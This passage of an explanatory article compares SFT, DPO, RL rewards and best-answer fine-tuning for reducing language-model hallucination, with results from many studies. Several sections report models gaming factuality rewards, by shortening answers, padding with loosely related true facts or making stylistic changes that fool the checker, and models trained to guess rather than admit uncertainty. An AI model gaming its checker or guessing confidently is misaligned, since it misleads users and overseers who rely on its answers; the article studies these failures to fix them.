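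The share of correct claims fell to 23.5%, and the number of wrong claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When Lin and colleagues instead used FactScore to rank only the biographies written from memory, the share of correct claims rose to 41.6%. The pattern was the same but smaller with SFT, where 35.7% of claims were correct after training on the biographies written with documents and 37.9% after training on the model's own.

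The argument against imitation therefore also applies to rankings, because the trained model copied the detail of the preferred answers without having the documents. Showing it worse answers as well didn't prevent the damage, and the DPO model did far worse than the model that only imitated the better-informed biographies.

### Why FLAME changes the demonstrations too

The same problem can arise before any ranking starts. Lin and colleagues ran SFT on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. The pretrained model, given five examples in its prompt, wrote biographies with an average of 15.3 correct and 13.5 wrong claims. After SFT, the averages were 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong. If developers rank answers only after this stage, training on the rankings has to reverse the increase in wrong claims.

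FLAME therefore uses the SFT model to separate prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The demonstrations for factual prompts are answers sampled from the pretrained model, while the other prompts keep their human-written demonstrations. Becker and colleagues tested only this half of FLAME when they found that it did not help Qwen 3.

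Ordinary DPO made the model more helpful but also added errors. The SFT model rated the sampled answers for how well they followed instructions, and after training on those ratings, the new model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model. Its biographies were about 22% longer, with 3.5 more correct claims and 8.2 more wrong ones. On the other two test sets, it added more correct claims than wrong ones. Answers gained 6.2 correct claims and 5.6 wrong ones on the factual prompts in AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, and 6.9 correct claims and 1.0 wrong one on FAVA, a set of questions that require knowledge.

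FLAME adds factuality pairs to the ordinary ones. For each factual prompt, it pairs the highest-scoring answer on a fact check with the lowest-scoring one, unless the two differ too much in helpfulness. Lin and colleagues tested the new demonstrations and the new pairs separately and together. The shares are averages over answers, so they do not exactly match the claim counts.

| Demonstrations for factual prompts | Preference pairs | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Biographies: share correct | AlpacaEval factual prompts: share correct | FAVA: share correct |
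|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Ordinary | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Human-written | With factuality pairs | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Model's own | Ordinary | 24.0 / 28.7 | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Model's own | With factuality pairs | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Replacing the demonstrations improved biographies more than adding factuality pairs did (4.0 points against 2.6), but the factuality pairs helped more on the other two tests. The combined method produced biographies with 1.3 more correct claims and 6.5 fewer wrong ones than standard training. It also won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model, so the improvement didn't make it less helpful. A version of the human-demonstration model trained only on factuality pairs won 40.8%.

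The combined model still got more than half of its biographical claims wrong. The pretrained model got 53.1% right but wrote much less. Part of FLAME's improvement also comes from writing less about obscure subjects. For example, when asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one.

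### Reversing preferences that reward falsehood

Developers already have large collections of preference pairs, but in some pairs the preferred answer is the less accurate one. For example, a judge might prefer a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the plain answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes F-DPO, a method that labels every answer factual or hallucinated and swaps the two answers in a pair if only the preferred one is hallucinated.

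F-DPO also changes the DPO loss for pairs in which exactly one answer is factual:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here *m* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Δ*h* is 1 when only the preferred answer is factual and 0 when both answers have the same label. In ordinary DPO, the push on a pair fades as the model learns to separate the two answers. With β at 0.1, it starts at 50% of its maximum and falls below 1% by the time *m* reaches 50. In F-DPO, with λ at 100 as in the main experiments, the push is still above 99% when *m* is 50 if Δ*h* is 1. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing false answers down long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

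Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 pairs of answers from a public preference collection and from correct answers to which a model had added two or three subtle errors. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers and also graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Own test: before | Own test: DPO | Own test: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
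|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

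On prompts like those in training, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, while F-DPO lowered it for six. Swapping the pairs explains only part of this difference. For Qwen2 7B, the rate was 23.8% with ordinary DPO, 17.6% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the changed loss alone, and 8.2% with both.

F-DPO barely reduced hallucination on AlpacaEval, where rates were already low. Qwen3 8B, which improved most on the first test, hallucinated more often on AlpacaEval after F-DPO than before.

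Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the answers. It was instructed to label vague, incomplete and unverifiable answers as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could get the same label as a false film title. Its grades also reflected more than factual accuracy. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with a request for help breaking encryption and 9 to F-DPO's refusal. But its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers.

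The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is a more independent check because it needs no judge. Qwen2.5 14B picked the true option 50.0% of the time before this training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. SFT on factually correct demonstrations lowered the figure to 39.3%. This fits the argument against imitation, although choosing among given options differs from answering from memory.

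Chaduvula and colleagues also removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated, as in the ranking of four wrong film titles. Without these pairs, two of the five models they tested hallucinated less and three hallucinated more, so the pairs did not consistently increase hallucination.

### Rewarding accuracy during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a fast fact-checker because it scores each new answer as the model produces it. VeriScore, a web-searching successor to FactScore, took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to less than five seconds by checking claims in parallel.

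Some researchers wanted to improve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than comparable models that don't reason this way. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, proposes rewarding each reasoning step that the evidence supports, as well as a correct final answer.

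Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for the share of correct claims learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well leaves another loophole. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three terms:

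$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

*F* is the number of correct claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The logarithm gives each additional correct claim a smaller bonus than the one before. The last term adds μ if another model rates the new answer above one the model produced before training.

The table applies this reward to the three biographies, with λ set to an invented value of 0.1 and the last term left out. It also shows the simpler reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which is 1 if the checker finds no error in the answer and 0 otherwise.

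| Biography | Correct / all claims | Share correct | Reward with a detail bonus | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 / 20 | 75% | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 6 / 10 | 60% | 0.74 | 0 |
| C | 3 / 3 | 100% | 0.89 | 1 |

The detail bonus puts A first, despite its five errors. By setting λ, the developer therefore partly decides how much a correct fact counts relative to an error.

With this reward, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six tests. The answers also contained 23% more correct claims, and another model chose them over the original model's answers at least half the time. Shorter answers therefore can't account for the improvement. But the researchers used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original version for the final evaluation, so any systematic error in VeriScore could affect both.

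Chen, Asai and colleagues report that after training with an all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 8B kept nearly all its correct claims and made far fewer false ones, with a hallucination rate 39.3% lower in long answers. Such a reward seems to favor short answers, because each added claim is another chance for an error. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with three claims is free of errors 73% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model may have kept the answers from shrinking, as may the rule that stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

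The all-or-nothing reward also reduced hallucination more than DPO or VeriScore, a reward based on the share of correct claims. The paper's introduction gives hallucination rates of 76.2% before training, 66.9% after DPO, 51.7% with the VeriScore reward and 45.8% with the all-or-nothing reward. Its results section puts the starting rate at 61.9%, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages. The VeriScore reward lowered the model's AlpacaEval result by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues think partial credit lets a model gain reward through stylistic changes that mislead the checker.

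Their evaluation is more independent of the training check than most. During training, a Qwen model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages, while in the final test, OpenAI models extracted and checked individual claims. The training check detects only contradictions. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person and no retrieved page mentions that detail, the answer can still earn the full reward.

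None of these checks measures what an answer leaves out, except indirectly through a bonus for detail. Biography C is completely accurate, but it might not mention that Ron Howard directs films. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a method from 2025, therefore targets both the share of the answer's claims that are true and the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. If a good biography needed 30 facts, and these included every correct claim in A and C, A would cover 50% of them and C 10%. The method compares the answer with a checklist written in advance, which avoids searching the web during training. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also rewards coverage, using a separate list of required information for each question.

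### From biographies to other kinds of hallucination

Biographies are popular in this research partly because they are easy to check. Tian and colleagues chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages because their checker relied on those articles. They warn that the method may not work in niche fields without good reference texts, where a model is also more likely to be guessing. Lin and colleagues tried to improve the checker by having it skip sentences without factual content, such as "Of course", but the filter made mistakes, and wrong claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8.

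Hallucinations are much easier to check for when software can detect them directly. Some models can call tools, such as a program that runs code, if the developer has listed them in the instructions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a test in which the model sometimes tried to call a tool when none was available. NVIDIA sampled 32 answers to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems and built about 50,000 preference pairs. It favored correct solutions and, when no tools were available, marked any answer that tried to use one as worse.

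After only 50 steps of DPO, or 6,400 pairs, the model tried to use nonexistent tools in 0.7% of its answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, down from 8.33%. On a mathematics competition, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero. Accuracy also rose by about four points on both tests, which is unsurprising because the training pairs also favored correct answers.

This is a narrow kind of hallucination, and the model can avoid it without knowing anything about the world, because its instructions show which tools it has. NVIDIA also mixed a small amount of SFT into the DPO training and did not test SFT alone, so the result can't show how much the rejected answers contributed. The released model doesn't use this DPO stage, because reinforcement learning had already worked about as well.

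## Are the worse answers needed, or is the best sampled answer enough?

A model trained on rankings usually learns both from its own answers and from which of them are worse. Best-answer fine-tuning also uses the model's own answers, but it trains the model to imitate only the best of several samples and discards the rest. If this reduced hallucination as much as PPO or DPO does, the rejected answers would be useful only for choosing the best one.

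### What selection keeps and discards

Best-answer fine-tuning keeps only the winner, "Solo", from the earlier ranking of four answers to the Han Solo question. It uses that answer as a new demonstration and discards the other three and their order. The winner alone provides 2 of the 4.6 bits that a ranking of four answers can carry. The discarded information includes the judgment that "I don't know" is better than "Rogue One", the comparison that discourages guessing.

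The discarded answers still become less likely, because probabilities sum to one. Imagine that the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly, so that after a round of training it gives each answer the probability that this answer would have been the best of four samples. If the answer has probability *p* and the better answers have a combined probability of *a*, its new probability is

$$(1-a)^4-(1-a-p)^4$$

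The first term is the chance that no sample ranks above the answer, and the second removes the cases where the answer is never sampled. The table uses the same invented starting probabilities as the earlier PPO example.

| Answer | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo." | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| "I think it was Solo, but I'm not certain." | 10% | 17% | 2.5% |
| "I don't know." | 20% | 18% | 0.3% |
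| "Rogue One." | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

The model almost stops saying "Rogue One" without training on it as a rejected answer. It also almost stops saying "I don't know". Two rounds of choosing the best of four samples have the same effect here as one round of choosing the best of 16.

Real training is less exact, and each round needs fresh samples from the updated model. The samples must also include a correct answer or an honest "I don't know", or the model will imitate a falsehood. Developers can avoid this by keeping only answers that pass a check and dropping the prompt if none does.

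### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the two benefits separately, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts in three ways:

| Training data | Method | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers written by people | SFT | |
| The best of several answers sampled from the model | SFT | The benefit of the model's own answers |
| The same best answers, each with a rejected partner from the same samples | DPO or another contrastive method | The benefit of the worse answers |

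It is hard to give DPO and best-answer fine-tuning equal data and compute. DPO processes two answers per prompt and also needs the reference model's probabilities for both. Lin and colleagues scored 4,950 biographies, ten for each of 495 people, and compared every biography with the nine others about the same person. Without ties, this gives 45 pairs per person, or more than 22,000 in all, whereas best-answer fine-tuning would have had 495 demonstrations. The fifth-best biography of ten is the preferred answer in five pairs and the rejected one in four.

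The SFT copies would also need DPO's built-in penalty for moving away from the original model, because Kaplan and colleagues found that such a penalty can protect stored facts by itself.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) treated on-policy sampling and lowering the probability of worse answers as separate factors. They found that methods with either one generally did better than imitating a fixed set of answers. Their finding is about preference training in general, not hallucination, but it suggests that each factor can partly replace the other. Researchers who add both at once could therefore easily credit an improvement to the wrong one.

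### The value of a model's own correct answers

The clearest figures for on-policy answers come from mathematics, where software can check the final result. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy, not hallucination. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and used these for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the SFT model, kept up to four correct ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained by SFT on twice as many problems.

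Some of that gain could have come from seeing several solutions to each problem, so Setlur and colleagues also compared training sets with the same problems and only one solution per problem. Training on the model's own solutions still did more than 1% better than training on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini, which were far more capable models. The pretrained model already gave solutions like its own a higher probability, so Setlur and colleagues think it had less to memorize.

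For factual questions, selecting the best sampled answer may also remove most unknown facts from the demonstrations, without the laborious sorting that Gekhman and colleagues did. If a model samples an answer and a reliable checker passes it, the model probably knew the fact, although lucky guesses would still get through.

But as Setlur and colleagues increased the number of self-generated solutions to the same problems from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell. Their checker tested only the final answer, so it accepted solutions with irrelevant or wrong steps, and the model learned those steps too. When the researchers deliberately inserted such steps, the trained model was worse than the SFT model that had supplied the solutions. Training on long factual answers has the same weakness. If a judge chose biography A in the earlier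 example for its 15 correct claims, the model would also be trained to imitate its five errors.

### What wrong solutions add in mathematics

Setlur and colleagues next used the wrong solutions by running DPO on pairs of complete correct and incorrect solutions. This gave no improvement over SFT, even after they tuned β. This may be because a wrong solution usually contains many good steps, and DPO makes those less likely along with the mistake.

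A more careful version worked. For each wrong solution, they sampled continuations from every step to find the one after which the model was least likely to reach the correct answer. They cut the solution off there and used the shortened text as the rejected answer. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with SFT on eight times as many problems. Training on only the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to SFT on twice as many.

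Those multiples sound larger than the gains they represent. In the fitted trends, the SFT error rate was roughly proportional to *D*<sup>−0.15</sup> on GSM8K and *D*<sup>−0.05</sup> on MATH, a harder set, where *D* is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH, and doubling it means about 10% and 3% fewer.

The extra sampling also means that the methods were not compared at equal compute, and it shows where each solution went wrong, which a ranking of whole solutions does not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rejected answers help when their mistakes have been located, but weak evidence that they help in general.

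Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of right and wrong answers more cleanly in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had the model in training generate eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one copy only to make the correct solutions more likely, and another only to make the wrong ones less likely. Both copies used on-policy answers, so using them could not explain the difference between the copies. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

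| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

A model can evidently improve a great deal without imitating any correct answer. With one attempt, which is what a user normally sees, the copy trained on correct solutions and the copy trained on wrong ones performed similarly, though the first did slightly better on AIME, a competition with few problems. The difference was larger over many attempts, where training only on correct solutions had made the model's answers less varied. The contrast was sharper on a second model, Qwen3-4B. Training on correct solutions brought no improvement, while training on wrong ones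 raised accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reached when allowed to reason at length.

Training on wrong solutions can work because the probability taken from a wrong token goes mostly to the alternatives that already had high probability. A negative advantage in PPO has the same effect.

Making a model's wrong answers less likely helps when one of its alternative answers is right. The untrained Qwen model could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so making its wrong answers less likely often led it to a solution it could already find. This helps little with a birthday the model never learned, because nearly all the alternatives are also wrong.

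The size of the penalty also matters for facts. In Zhu, Xia and colleagues' method, the push on a sampled token with probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty about 25 times weaker than one with a probability of 0.5. They consider this an advantage because it protects things the model is rightly confident about, such as grammar, but it would also protect a misconception the model is confident about.

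### Why imitation may leave tempting errors in place

In the Han Solo table, "Rogue One" had to lose probability as "Solo" gained it, because there were only four possible answers. In a real model, the added probability can come from many thousands of other answers, and on questions outside the training set, the probability of the most likely wrong answer may hardly change.

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on correct answers to school science questions. On test questions, the correct answers became more likely and unrelated text less likely, but the most plausible wrong answers became only slightly less likely.

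They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on wrong answers and scored each option by its log probability under the first copy minus its log probability under the second. Accuracy was 60.0% before training, 66.3% with the first copy alone and 81.2% with both copies. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, though 128 examples are far too few to have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. Wrong options from the same question worked better than wrong answers to other questions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the same idea for reasoning problems and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions.

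Hamdan and Yuret suggest that wrong answers could also reduce hallucination, but they measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their pair of models can't easily write answers. Using sentence endings from an unrelated test as the wrong answers still raised accuracy on the science questions to about 70%, so part of the gain must come from something other than learning which scientific claims are false.

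### Turning errors into new demonstrations

Evidence about hallucination itself comes from models that describe images. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) shows how to use rejected answers without a contrastive loss. The experiments mainly used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had already been through SFT.

The model describes an image, and GPT-4 compares its description with a correct one, using a long list of error types. GPT-4 then writes questions and answers about whatever the model got wrong. If the model described three people in a picture of two, one question might be how many people are visible, with the answer "two". The model then trains on these questions and answers and the correct description with ordinary SFT. For book covers, the researchers found the mistakes by direct comparison instead of using GPT-4.

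They compared this method with SFT on the correct descriptions alone, and with DPO using the correct description as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one. Each method started from 10,000 images. The table shows results on CHAIR, which measures how often a model mentions objects that aren't in the image, so lower is better.

| Training | Book covers | Short captions | Long captions |
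|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SFT on correct descriptions | 34.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| DPO, correct description against the model's own | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| SFT with corrections of the model's errors | 26.5 | 26.2 | 25.4 |

Adding the model's descriptions as rejected answers gave mixed results. DPO beat plain SFT on two of the three data sets by this measure, but on only one by POPE, a test made up of questions about whether particular objects are present. Two other DPO methods, which built their pairs differently, did better, lowering CHAIR to between 26.2 and 29.4. The corrections had the lowest figure on every data set.

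The worse answers were useful here because they showed what to put in the next demonstrations. The model was never trained directly to lower the probability of its own faulty descriptions. But the comparison isn't equal, since the corrections add training text and, for two of the data sets, help from GPT-4. In a separate test, removing the list of error types cut the POPE score from 86.5 to 86.0, almost back to the untrained model's 85.9, so a vague instruction to find mistakes was apparently not enough.

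These are also closed-domain hallucinations, because the image supplies the facts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work for other uses of language models. When GPT-4 graded the accuracy of descriptions, models trained with DPO tended to do better than those trained with their method on the ten worst descriptions, which fits the idea that contrastive training mainly removes the most serious errors.

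### When the preferred answers were enough

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, June 2026), a study of code completion, gives the strongest evidence against the need for rejected answers. The researchers trained small models to fill a gap in a program. Such models often use a method, parameter, variable or software package that doesn't exist. The preferred answer in each pair was the line the developer had written. Three OpenAI models wrote plausible fakes for the rejected answers, often by changing a single name.

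Erfanian and colleagues trained models on about 100,000 pairs using three methods. SFT used only the developers' lines, while DPO and ORPO used both sides of each pair. ORPO is a contrastive method that keeps an SFT term on the preferred answer and needs no reference model. The table shows the share of gaps that each model filled exactly as the developer had, on a test built around hallucinations of this kind.

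| Model | Before | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

With ORPO, the fakes added at most one point, and DPO left both models much worse than before training. Exact match is strict, since a working line with a different variable name counts as a failure, but that can't explain such large gaps between DPO and the other methods.

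Erfanian and colleagues offer two reasons. First, they argue that the fakes were of about the right difficulty, so training on a well-chosen set of developers' lines already taught the model most of what it could learn by comparing those lines with the fakes. Second, they note that filling a gap requires stopping in the right place. Each developer's line ends where the gap ends, so SFT teaches the model to stop there. DPO can raise the probability of any text that differs from the fake, including text that continues past the gap.

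The stopping problem explains only a small part of DPO's failure on this test. Cutting the 7B model's completions to the right number of lines raised its score from 24.2% to 25.8%, though on another test the same correction raised it from 8.7% to 21.3%.

The explanation from difficulty is also incomplete. The researchers did not filter the main training set by difficulty, and SFT never uses the fakes, so the model learns the same thing from a developer's line whether or not a convincing fake exists. Even without this filtering, 83% of the fakes fooled at least two of three judge models. Difficulty did matter when the researchers used it to choose which gaps to train on. With 5,000 examples, training on gaps with easily spotted fakes led to a score of 32.7%, compared with 37.7% for gaps with the most convincing fakes. With about 16,600 examples, the difference fell below one point. Rejected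 answers can therefore help to choose demonstrations, but they help less when there are more demonstrations.

DPO may also have made the developers' lines less likely. Razin and colleagues found that this happens most when the two answers are similar, and many of these pairs differ by one name. ORPO's SFT term would guard against it. The paper mentions only four completed DPO and ORPO runs, enough for one per method and model size, so DPO might have done better with different settings.

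None of the training answers came from the models being trained. The study therefore compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations plus mistakes from other sources, which is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a model's best sampled answer. Much of the information needed to fill a gap is also in the surrounding code, so the task is closer to summarizing a document than to recalling a fact such as a birthday.

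### The test on facts recalled from memory

For open-domain questions, the closest evidence comes from biographies, and it is inconsistent. Tian and colleagues' DPO model made far fewer wrong claims than their SFT model, but they had trained the SFT model on all the sampled answers, good and bad. They did not train one on only the best of each ten answers, so the improvement could have come from selecting better answers, from making worse answers less likely, or from both.

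*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), a reproduction of FLAME, makes the benefit of ranking look less certain. It reports the results of retraining FLAME's 70-billion-parameter models, using rebuilt data and reward models because the original reward models were not public.

| Demonstrations for factual prompts | Supported claims after SFT | Supported claims after DPO |
|---|---|---|
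| Human-written, then ordinary pairs | 53.9% | 51.6% |
| Model's own, then pairs including factuality rankings | 54.6% | 54.2% |

Ranking by factuality made DPO less harmful to accuracy in biographies, but didn't raise accuracy above what SFT on the model's own answers had reached. FLAME beat the standard method by 2.6 points, less than half the 5.6 points that Lin and colleagues had reported. The second DPO stage also included pairs ranked for helpfulness, which may have offset some of the benefit of the factuality pairs. FLAME's SFT stage also trains the model on unchecked samples, so this comparison, like Tian and colleagues', lacks a model trained only on the best samples.

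Researchers could fill that gap with existing methods. They could take scored biographies like Tian and colleagues', run SFT on the best one for each person and DPO on the same biographies paired with worse ones, then count each model's correct claims, wrong claims and refusals. Until someone publishes such a test, the mathematics and image results are only indirect evidence of how the worse answers affect factual recall.

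### When selection leaves something out

Training on only the best sampled answer should miss less when the model is right more often. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, four samples will contain a correct answer 99.8% of the time, so best-answer fine-tuning can use almost every such question. Repeating the fine-tuning with fresh samples should then provide most of the benefit of also training on the rejected answers, provided the answers are short and the checker is reliable.

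If the model answers a prompt correctly only 5% of the time, four samples will include a correct answer just 19% of the time. A developer who keeps only correct answers therefore drops 81% of such prompts, even though the model hallucinates most on them. Training can use these prompts if it also learns from rejected answers. Rejected answers also help with long answers when even the best sample contains errors, as long as the training identifies those errors. Setlur and colleagues did this for individual steps, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues did it for individual objects.

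Lowering the probability of a false answer helps only if a better answer becomes more likely. When the model doesn't know the fact, the better answer is usually "I don't know". Selecting the best sample can teach that reply only if it is among the samples. With four samples, this happens 59% of the time if the reply has a probability of 20%, but only 4% of the time if it has a probability of 1%. Penalizing the false answers makes the reply more likely even when the model hasn't sampled it, though a reply with a probability of 1% at first gains only a very small share of the probability they lose.

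## Can either method teach a model to say that it does not know?

A few demonstrations can teach a model to say "I don't know", but teaching it when to say so is harder, and the reason differs between the two methods.

In SFT, the demonstrations of "I don't know" have to match the questions that the model being trained can't answer. Otherwise, the model learns some other rule that fits the demonstrations. Goldberg gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people, which he calls a "very weak proxy" for abstaining when it can't answer. Kang and colleagues' control model learned the phrase from randomly chosen questions, and it abstained without regard to whether it could answer.

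Ranking doesn't require finding out in advance what the model knows, because the judge sees the model's own answers and can rank the wrong ones lower. But ranking can only promote replies that the model produces, and after ordinary SFT a model may never abstain. The judge must also prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. A judge who doesn't notice the mistake, or who finds "I don't know" unhelpful, will teach the model to answer when it should abstain.

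Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of "I don't know", so that the reply appears among the model's samples, and then moving to reinforcement learning. Schulman similarly said in his talk, according to The Decoder, that demonstrations can teach a model to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit an error, while reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Goldberg warns that either method may teach a model to abstain too often.

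### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 0 when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With *c* = 1, the threshold is 50%. With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero, so even a random guess at a birthday is worth making.

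The order of the three replies doesn't determine this threshold. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*. Answering now pays when *p* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 0.5, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if *a* is 0.2, when it is more than 20% likely. Both scores put "I don't know" between a correct answer and a wrong one, so a judge who gave only the order would produce the same ranking in both cases. In general,

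$$\text{threshold}=\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A ranking gives the order of the three answers but not how far the abstention lies between the wrong and correct ones, and that distance matters here. The missing zero point in ranking-based scores is not a problem, because adding a constant to all three scores changes nothing.

The same gap limited Schulman's plan to use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to express doubt. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's ranking-based reward model gave no effective signal of how much better one answer was than another.

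Training on rankings still gives the model a threshold for attempting an answer, though nobody chose it. Suppose a judge always ranks a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. On questions that the model gets right 30% of the time, an attempt beats "I don't know" in 30% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones will therefore score "I don't know" higher, and will favor attempts only when more than half of them are right. Every comparison counts equally, whether the mistake is about a film title or a drug dose.

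If the reward model can recognize correct answers, the threshold for answering depends on how often the judges agree. Suppose 90% of them prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", but only 70% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, because the rest don't notice the mistake. The Bradley-Terry model converts these percentages into score gaps of 2.20 and 0.85, which put the threshold at 28%. This threshold reflects how easily judges notice errors and doesn't account for how much harm the errors do.

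Developers can avoid the problem by assigning the scores themselves. Goldberg proposes very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative ones for wrong answers, though he adds that this is "not easy to get right".

### Do the usual tests reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after fine-tuning largely because most tests of language models use *c* = 0. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Abstaining therefore never scores higher than guessing, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions may still score an abstention lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

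They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one of which admits uncertainty while the other always guesses. The second gets the higher score on almost every leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the main tests keep penalizing honesty. They want the main tests to change, and to state a confidence target in each question. A model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the threshold formula solved for *c*. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

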